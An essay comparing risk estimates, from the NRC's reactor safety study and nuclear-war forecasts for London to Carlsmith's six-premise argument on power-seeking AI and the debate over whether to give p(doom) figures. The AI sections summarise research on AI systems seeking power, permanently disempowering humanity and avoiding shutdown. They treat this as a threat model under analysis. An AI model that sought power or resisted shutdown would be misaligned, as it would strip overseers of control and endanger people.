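The NRC accepted the reviewers' findings in January 1979. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer endorsed the study's executive summary and did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. NRC staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, and they had to mention the wide uncertainty if they compared reactors with other dangers. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would also get the Lewis review.

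The commission offered no new estimate, but it let its staff keep using the method to compare accidents and designs when they had enough data, and it supported using the method more widely. An error that overstates the likelihood of two accident chains equally does not change which one matters more. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting the study's finding that small leaks and human errors mattered. The commission told its staff to give special attention to research and inspection priorities.

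Lewis was asked on television that month whether the findings might be right without anyone being able to tell. He answered "That's exactly right", according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He did not say that reactors were dangerous, though people who heard only that the government had disowned its safety study could easily have thought he had.

The decision discouraged people within the agency from using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) at all. "PRA was dead. For two months," Wellock wrote in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). Then, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling the method important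 for licensing, designing and inspecting reactors.

The method also returned in the NRC's safety goals. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces them to the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island. The NRC adopted the goals in 1986 as a policy that influenced its rules but was not itself a rule. According to the MIT lecturer Kadak (2008), one subsidiary goal was to keep the average rate of core damage below one event per 10,000 reactor-years. Regulators could compare an estimate with this threshold and ask for more safety work where a plant came too close to it.

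The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), also known as NUREG-1150, estimated the risks again, this time for five plants. It removed some pessimistic assumptions from the earlier work and added dangers that Rasmussen's team had recognised less clearly, such as leaking seals on the coolant pumps. Before finishing, the NRC asked an outside committee to review the work. Its chairman, Herbert Kouts, had belonged to the seven-member Lewis group, which had called the first study's peer review inadequate.

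### Counting meltdowns

Reactors have now run long enough for people to compare the estimates with experience, but the comparison depends on what counts as a meltdown. Rasmussen's team assumed for simplicity that if any of the core melted, nearly all of it would. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, which makes it a core melt by the study's definition, but little radioactivity escaped and the accident did far less harm than most people associate with a meltdown.

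American power reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the chance of a meltdown is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years is 2.5%. At one in 4,000, which was within the study's margin of error, it is 12%. The accident was therefore some evidence that the central estimate was too low, but a single event could not show by how much.

The world's power reactors have since accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years predicts about one. Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The table treats meltdowns as independent events and gives the chance of at least as many meltdowns as occurred if the predicted rate were right.

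| What the counter includes | Meltdowns | Observed rate | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Every site | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Every site except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

Counting every reactor that melted down makes the predicted rate look badly wrong, but leaving out Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once does not. One reason to count Fukushima once is that a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they were not independent. A reason to leave out Chernobyl is that it was a Soviet design unlike the American reactors in the study, though the years that similar reactors ran should then be left out too. Someone worried about the amount of radioactivity released would want to count every core. Others also count accidents that melted only part of the fuel in experimental reactors. The study estimated the risk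 for American plants of the 1970s, so testing it fairly on the whole world's reactors requires assuming that they were equally safe.

The NRC counted near misses to get more evidence than a handful of disasters could provide. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record, describes a 1982 analysis of 19,400 reports of problems at American plants between 1969 and 1979. The analysis identified 169 possible steps towards a serious accident, 52 of them significant. Analysts gave each of these a probability of leading to core damage, 100% in the case of Three Mile Island. Ten near misses with a 10% chance each count as one meltdown. But the analysts still have to judge what else could have gone wrong in each event, so the count isn't independent of the method it is meant to check.

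### The risk to a Londoner

Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war from failure rates, because no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in large Western cities wanted to know whether to leave. Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, tried to answer that question.

*Samotsvety nuclear risk forecasts March 2022* (2022) combined the judgments of eight forecasters. The group put the risk over the next month at 12 to 16 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) in San Francisco and most other large cities, and 1.5 to 2 times as high in London, or about 24 micromorts. At that level, someone with 50 years left to live would lose an average of about ten hours by staying. Individual forecasters' answers ranged from under a minute to about two days. The group did not recommend leaving,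 because most people would lose more time by moving than by staying.

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear security expert, responded on 26 March, working with researchers who were about to run the 2022 tournament described earlier. His *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022) called the reasoning behind the estimate questionable. Samotsvety had started from a low risk of nuclear war and judged attacks on civilians even less likely. Scoblic hoped that better forecasts would make policymakers take probabilities more seriously, so he had reason not to dismiss the exercise as meaningless.

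He also gave his own estimates, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used as a starting point for his own calculation. In *Ukraine Post #8*, Mowshowitz describes a comparison that divided the danger into steps and set the author's relatively high estimate beside the forecasters' lower one. Readers could then see which steps produced the disagreement and replace only the ones on which they found the expert more convincing.

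As with the safety measures discussed earlier, even a tenfold correction matters only if it changes whether someone should act. It would raise the average loss for a person who stays in London from ten hours to just over four days. That should change the mind of someone who would lose two days by working from a relative's house, but not of someone who would lose a month's pay.

Samotsvety later recalled putting the chance of a nuclear strike on London that month at about 0.01%. As with extinction, the outcome could not show whether that estimate was too low. Zvi called scoring rules and bets useless here, and thought forecasters could only judge afterward whether their reasoning had been good.

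In October 2022, after the war had escalated, the group published a new estimate as a chain of steps. *Samotsvety nuclear risk update October 2022* (Sempere and Yagudin, 2022) gives two versions, one allowing up to a month for each step and the other up to a year.

| Step | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear war then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
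| London is then hit | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The totals differ by a factor of about 18, but the first chain can last up to three months and the second up to three years. They are estimates of different things, so a critic who used one to dispute the other would be inventing a disagreement.

Only the first step has been tested, since Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in the following year and the later steps depend on the first. The 16% forecast has a Brier score of 0.026, compared with 0.0004 for a forecast of 2%, which is a small difference. Samotsvety (2022) estimated the expected loss from staying in London at 2 to 300 hours and provided a template in which readers could enter their own figures. A critic could use it to change one number and see how the result changes.

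### Experts, superforecasters and eighty years of peace

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a larger survey, of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters. The median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people in a single catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Specialists in AI risk had also been more worried than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

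The historical record does little to show whether the specialists' 5% or the superforecasters' 1% is closer to the truth. Spread evenly over the 21 years to 2045, these estimates imply annual risks of about 0.24% and 0.05%. At those rates, the chance of getting through eighty years without such a catastrophe is 82% and 96% respectively. The absence of one since 1945 favours the lower estimate, but only by a factor of about 1.2. The comparison assumes that the danger has stayed constant through the Cold War and after it.

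The two groups agreed more about what to do, and both thought highly of a secure communications network for leaders to use in a crisis. An official choosing among such measures could use this agreement without deciding whose probability estimate was right.

Congress had meanwhile asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine how analysts assess the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. In their 2023 report, the Academies stressed that direct evidence is scarce and that any estimate must rely heavily on expert judgment. They treated risk analysis as one aid to decisions about nuclear policy and wanted analysts to explain their assumptions and uncertainties clearly to officials. Their position was close to the one the NRC had reached in 1979, though the NRC had data on thousands of component failures.

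### Wider error bars and different inputs

Lewis and Scoblic each thought an estimate rested on poor reasoning. Lewis's group widened the range around the one it criticized, and Scoblic substituted other numbers. A wider range, like different numbers, can change the risk that a decision-maker should use.

Rasmussen's team described most of its uncertainties with log-normal distributions, in which a value five times too high is as likely as one five times too low. The average of such a distribution is higher than its median, because the high values add more than the low ones take away. If 90% of the distribution lies within a factor k of the median in either direction, then

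average = median × exp(½ × (ln k / 1.645)²).

For the narrow range (k = 5), the average is 1.6 times the median, and for the wide range (k = 30), it is 8.5 times the median. If the median risk of a meltdown is one in 20,000, the average is therefore about one in 12,000 for the narrow range and one in 2,400 for the wide one. The later safety goal, one in 10,000, lies between these averages. A regulator who applied it to the average could have approved a reactor using the narrow range and rejected it using the wide one, although the median was the same in both.

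This calculation does not show that Lewis's criticism made reactors look more dangerous, because the factor of 30 is hypothetical and the result holds only if the median stays the same. If the industry's analysts were right that the study's average was 12 times too high, the corrected average would be about one in 150,000. The NRC could not have known from the Lewis review alone whether to raise or lower the estimate, and it did not try to correct it. It stopped relying on the study's total risk estimate but kept using parts of the analysis.

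People who had wanted the total risk estimate to reassure the public lost the most, since they could no longer claim that reactors were 10,000 times safer than other hazards. Engineers deciding which valve to test more often lost very little, because they were comparing two accident chains within the same plant, and the reviewers had endorsed that use of the method.

Scoblic's readers had a different problem. A Londoner thinking of leaving had to compare the risk with the cost of moving, and could not do so knowing only that the forecasters were overconfident. Rival inputs made the comparison possible, but the Londoner then had to choose between a nuclear expert and forecasters with a good record on other questions. Someone who trusted both about equally could average the two estimates. If the higher were ten times the lower, the average would be 5.5 times the lower, or about two and a half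 days of life lost by staying.

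## AI catastrophe estimates: critics who gave numbers and critics who declined

In 2021, people who had all read the same report on AI put the chance of the catastrophe it described at anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Averaging two estimates is reasonable when one is ten times the other, but the average of these two figures is 38.5%, and it would still be about 38.5% if the lower one were a thousand times higher. A reader can learn from the disagreement only by looking at how each person reached their figure.

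### Six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks one route to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith then worked for Open Philanthropy, which later funded the debate described earlier between sceptics and people worried about AI. His premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy. The danger is that some of these systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

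Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. Open Philanthropy sent a draft to outside reviewers and asked them to do the same. On its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it told them that "even rough probabilities in this respect are preferable to words like 'plausible'". Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers, which he collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The table shows his figures beside those of two philosophers, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

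| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Tarsney ÷ Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% | 0.7 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look worth using | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
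| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 0.8 |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 160,000 |

Carlsmith preferred numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because he thought they would make it easier for people to disagree productively. His overall estimate, the product of the probabilities he gave to six premises, was rough. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and between about 1% and 40% when he gave every premise a low or high probability. He also pointed out that AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, so the product was a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe.

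In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but his note gives no new figures for the premises, so a critic cannot tell from it which ones he changed. Modest increases would have been enough, since raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives just over 10%. If he had changed only his figure for humanity permanently losing power, it would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%.

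### What the reviewers' numbers showed

The median reviewer's total was a little under 3%, but reviewers reached their totals for very different reasons. Tarsney's total was about 160,000 times Thorstad's, and two premises explain most of that gap. Tarsney's probability that safe systems would be much harder to build was 500 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humanity would permanently lose power was 100 times Thorstad's. Together, these two premises account for a factor of 50,000, and the other four for a factor of about three. If Thorstad had accepted Tarsney's figures on those two premises, his total would have risen from one in 4.5 million to about 1%.

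Thorstad's written comments fit this pattern. He wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would tend to seek power and doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. But he also asked for more clarity about what counts as planning, and a reader who hadn't seen the numbers could have thought this was his main objection.

Thorstad's figure is so close to zero that doubt about it should raise a reader's estimate of the risk, as it did for the safety reports discussed earlier. A reader who thinks there is a 95% chance that Thorstad's total is right and a 5% chance that Tarsney's is should put the risk at about 0.18%, roughly 8,000 times Thorstad's figure. The $1 billion safety measure discussed earlier was worth buying at any risk above 0.1%, so this reader could think Thorstad is very probably right and still support it.

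Two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the risk at about 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace gave a 10% chance that such systems would be possible by 2070, and a 95% chance that, if the next two premises held as well, some would do over $1 trillion of damage. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for those two premises. If such systems do become possible, Wallace's other figures imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's imply 2.5%, so faster progress in AI should worry Wallace much more than the engineer.

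Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer who studies AI governance, gave a total probability of 0.4%, though he found it hard to assign a probability to Carlsmith's central claim because he could not picture the world it described. He wondered whether humanity would count as having lost power if computer copies of human minds ended up running everything, and could see a case for either answer.

### Does a chain of premises bias the answer?

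Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that breaking a catastrophe into steps tends to make it look unlikely, because people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% fell between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the method more than the evidence.

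Soares suggested breaking survival into steps as well. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the danger seriously. Someone who assigned these steps probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%, and so the chance of catastrophe at 77.5%. These were not Soares's own figures. The example shows that the same moderate uncertainty can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one a forecaster breaks into steps.

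Carlsmith replied that some predictions really are unlikely because they require many things to happen, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. When several steps share a cause, he thought the forecaster should make that cause a premise. In Nate Silver's forecast of Trump's nomination, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

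Carlsmith and Soares each estimated the risk using three premises and then six. Carlsmith got about 5% both times, while Soares got 77% with three and 69% with six, and took the drop as a sign that adding premises biases the estimate downward. The number of premises made much less difference than the beliefs they started with. This is weak evidence, however, because each already had a rough answer in mind, and Carlsmith admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

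*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) starts from survival instead, classifying the ways humanity could survive and using them to produce rough estimates of p(doom). Listing alternative ways to survive does not avoid Soares's problem, because catastrophe then requires every one of them to fail. With four independent ways, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 66%. By contrast, humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, so the failure of any one is enough for catastrophe.

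### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports that their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%, compared with his original 5%.

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but expected people to contain the damage. Their medians for the first three premises, that dangerous systems will be possible, in demand and easier to build than safe ones, were 80%, 90% and 58%. These multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three premises, which cover the steps from deployment to catastrophe, were 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%.

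Part of that gap concerned values. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanently losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. He considered this largely a philosophical question, on which he saw less reason to defer to good forecasters.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their direct answer. Soares's theory predicts a gap in that direction, but multiplying medians can produce one by itself. Suppose three forecasters each judge two premises. One says 50% and 5%, another 5% and 50%, and the last 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, and the two medians multiply to 0.25%. But the forecasters' own products are 2.5%, 2.5% and 0.25%, with a median of 2.5%.

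Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to put the risk lower than he did. He accepted that he had to lower it somewhat, because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident.

### Thorstad without a number

Five years after his review, Thorstad attacked much of the same argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) without offering a probability. He disputed the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek power because power helps them achieve it. Carlsmith relied on this idea to argue that safe systems would be hard to build and that some dangerous ones would seek power.

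Thorstad replies that people do not pursue useful things by any means available. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He argues that nobody has shown this to be likely.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, most of the goals an agent might have give it a reason to keep its options open, and so to avoid shutdown. He objects that counting possible goals does not show which ones an agent is likely to have. As he points out, there are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make him likely to harm her.

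Thorstad then changes the model so that, instead of shutting down, the agent can enter a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would do so. So either AI developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or counting goals is a bad way to predict behaviour.

These objections undercut the argument from power-seeking, so critics can make them without estimating the risk. But they do not justify the 0.1% in Thorstad's 2021 review, because a reader could accept the whole paper and still think the risk was 5%.

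Thorstad also gives some evidence that the danger is small. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about future systems because, as Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper, a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

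The lack of a number matters more when he turns to policy. He suggests that doubts about AI risk may make work on problems such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. How much more attractive depends on how much risk remains once the argument from power-seeking fails, which the paper does not estimate.

### The case for declining

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in public policy because they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly, which would require people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up. A probability can help to justify such a law only if the forecaster can explain to a sceptic how they arrived at it.

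Narayanan and Kapoor accept that whether an event has a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro had precedents, such as failed negotiations and countries withdrawing from treaties. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps in judging whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people could control it.

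A forecaster might instead reason from a theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, and estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament varied by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet, because computers run faster in the cold.

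The size of the disagreement shows that many forecasters must be badly wrong, but not that all of them are. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about explanation is stronger. Carlsmith published his reasons for every premise, so a sceptic can see where each figure came from, but most of the figures still rest on his judgment. A citizen who lost money because of a law based on his 5% estimate could fairly ask why Carlsmith's judgment should count for more than Thorstad's.

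### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but none why they might underestimate it. They defend this in a footnote, saying that the burden of justifying high estimates falls on the people who are using them to argue for laws that restrict freedom. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to call for restrictive laws.

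This is a reasonable rule for deciding who must argue first, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. A government could decide that nobody had justified a restriction and still think the danger might be serious.

Drug companies bear the burden of proof in their field. They must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, because their customers would bear the harm. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. AI companies also expose people to risks they never agreed to, and those people could ask the companies to prove their products safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle protects people from unjustified laws, but it does not settle what the state owes people whom others put at risk.

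### Is the refusal neutral?

A critic who calls a risk impossible to estimate has to be careful not to imply an estimate elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the 15% estimate from Lina Khan, a self-described optimist, was about a thousand times what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. That puts their limit for the label at about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. Their remark is about what counts as techno-optimist, so it does not commit them to any estimate of the risk itself.

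Narayanan and Kapoor go further on policy, writing that governments should reject restrictions on AI development because these are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). They left their reasons for a later essay. People can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Most know that flying through a storm is more dangerous than flying around it, though few could state the chance of a crash. But people learned this from many flights, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument there is no comparable record for AI and extinction.

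The word "unnecessary" creates a bigger problem, because it implies either that the risk would be acceptable without restrictions or that something less drastic would deal with it. The first implication puts an upper bound on the risk.

A reader who commented on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also questioned their advice that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", asking why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

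Narayanan and Kapoor's test excludes anything bought purely as insurance. Fire insurance is a waste of money if the chance of a fire is negligible, yet most homeowners want it. In the invented table of plans discussed earlier, every plan except having no rules had some downside even when the danger was slight, so those plans would fail the test unless they had other benefits. But when the danger was serious, no plan did worse than having no rules. They say that suitable policies exist, and some clearly do. Better software security, for instance, would be worth paying for even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. But a government that adopted only such policies would be acting as if the risk were at the bottom of its range.

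### What the defenders of numbers reply

Hickman argues that Narayanan and Kapoor also have a model of the future but leave out the numbers. If restrictions would increase the risk, Hickman asks, by how much? If some policies suit a range of estimates, what is the range? The second question is easier to answer. It is also more useful to an official, because a policy that suits every risk from 0.01% to 1% may be a poor choice at 10%.

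One of Hickman's examples is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Two days before it reached 70%, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a good example of a forecast giving people information that the news did not. But people could see within weeks which was right, and they can't do that with forecasts of extinction.

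Hickman uses invented numbers to show how forecasts can reveal a disagreement. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The doubter thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

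The doubter's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a present estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the one in a million the doubter gave. Hickman calls the change a tenfold increase, which would have been consistent, but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. The mistake supports both sides of the debate over whether critics should give numbers. Nobody could have caught it if the doubter had said "I would become somewhat more worried", but it also shows how easily even a professional can go wrong with very small probabilities.

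### A median without probabilities

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, describes the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They presented it as the median outcome and wrote that they had not tried to quantify probabilities. They also made predictions that would help people tell whether AI was behaving like earlier technologies.

A median implies only that the chance of something more dramatic is about 50%, and it leaves open how bad the worst outcomes could be. Carlsmith, whose estimate is a little above 10%, also thinks humanity will probably avoid the catastrophe he describes, so their median does not contradict his estimate.

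The essay also argues that drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Whether to take those measures then depends partly on how likely it is that AI is not normal. Suppose the good they would do if AI is not normal is 20 times the harm they would do if it is. They would be worthwhile if the chance that AI is not normal were above one in 21, or about 5%. Opponents would have to argue that the chance is lower, that the ratio is less favourable, or that the measures would fail in both cases.

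*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, disputes the idea that "speculative" risks can be treated as a separate, low-priority category. But much of the argument is about things people can check. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and mention a hospital tool that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The AI Futures Project answers that 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Both examples can be accurate, and the next few years will show which is more typical.

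Some replies explain why the other side holds its views instead of answering them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the author admits to sharing the wish. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that people in AI safety give a high p(doom) to show their commitment. Both suggestions may be correct, but neither shows how accurate the beliefs are.

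By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had published a policy essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

### Alarmed, but against the number

People can also reject p(doom) because they think it does too little to convey the danger. Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction from AI is very likely, gives five objections in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. One is that people with the same number may have very different models, as with Wallace and the software engineer, who both gave 2%. He also says that people use their p(doom) like a star sign, that most lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing an intuition into a figure can distort it.

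His remaining objection is that the risk depends on what people do. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if companies race to build superintelligence and 5% if governments agree on a strict treaty. If they give the treaty a 20% chance, their p(doom) is 41%. If negotiations go well and they raise the treaty's chance to 80%, their p(doom) falls to 14%, though they have not changed their mind about how dangerous AI is.

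A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is harder to avoid for AI than for other risks. Analysts can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and climate researchers can describe a world without climate policies. But AI is dangerous only because people build it, and companies work on controlling it as part of making it useful, so nobody can say what "no precautions" would mean.

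Yudkowsky prefers to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction, but some readers found that question no clearer. One compared it to asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 what minimum policy would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance to 50%, 10% or 1%. Answering Yudkowsky's question therefore still requires choosing a probability as a target.

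When an interviewer asked Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, for his p(doom), he said he was not particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. But Nanda was one of Carlsmith's reviewers and had given a probability for each of the six premises, with an overall estimate of 9%. The two responses are compatible because Carlsmith's form asked about defined events and left room for reasons, while the interviewer wanted a single number.

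### How officials and the public heard the numbers

Khan's 15% estimate bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it typical of a process in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague impressions. "Let's just cut the charade of quantification!" the two wrote. They preferred the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on AI risk because it was blunt, though they strongly disagreed with it.

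The public reaction in September 2026 was the opposite of Khan's. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew more than 110 million views, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. In backing Coxon, Hubinger gave his estimate and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reports that people outside the companies increasingly heard such warnings as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

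Khan's 15% sounded like optimism and Hubinger's 10% like an emergency, so the speakers' other remarks probably mattered more than their numbers. The comparison with other industries is still informative. Hubinger's figure works out at about 1% a year, which is a hundred times the limit American regulators set as a goal for reactor core damage, an accident that would usually kill nobody.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that week, gave a warning without a number. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Officials can learn from this warning, unlike from a bare 10%, which condition they would have to change, but not how much a partial improvement in those methods would help.

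The reviewers' numbers, like the tournament's, were most useful for finding where people disagreed. The totals were much less useful, since an official could find a reviewer's total to support almost any policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give a number, which kept their criticism of the evidence separate from a guess they could not have justified and avoided giving readers another figure to anchor on. But their policy advice that restrictions were unnecessary was a judgment about the danger, and it needed as much support as the estimates they had criticised.

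## The dispute over the AI 2027 timeline model

People can check a timeline estimate within a few years, so the dispute over AI 2027 provides a record of what happened to a forecast after a critic attacked it without offering an alternative.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague stories are more likely to come true, but people learn less from them.

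The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These can both be true. For example, a forecast that gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other half over later decades, has 2027 as its most likely year and a median at the end of 2029. But almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and many would have remembered only the year in the title.

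titotal had been content to wait for the predictions to fail. When the story kept spreading, he read the 300 or so lines of code behind the forecast of when AI would out-program people.

### What METR measures

The forecast starts from the time horizon described earlier. METR measures it by giving AI systems software and machine-learning tasks, each rated by how long a human expert would need. These ratings indicate how hard the tasks are, and the AI probably finishes them much faster. A system's 50% horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, is longer than its 80% horizon because it fails more often on longer tasks.

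The measurement depends on the people as well as the AI. METR's human testers were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, and titotal points out that horizons would be much shorter if METR compared AI with experts doing familiar work. The latest figures are also very uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR, where Cotra works, had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test has few tasks that long, and its staff often had to guess how long a person would need for them.

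Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the historical rate and about 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 team wanted to know when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. Two of the forecasters, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose the 80% horizon that such a system would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years of work because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real research programming.

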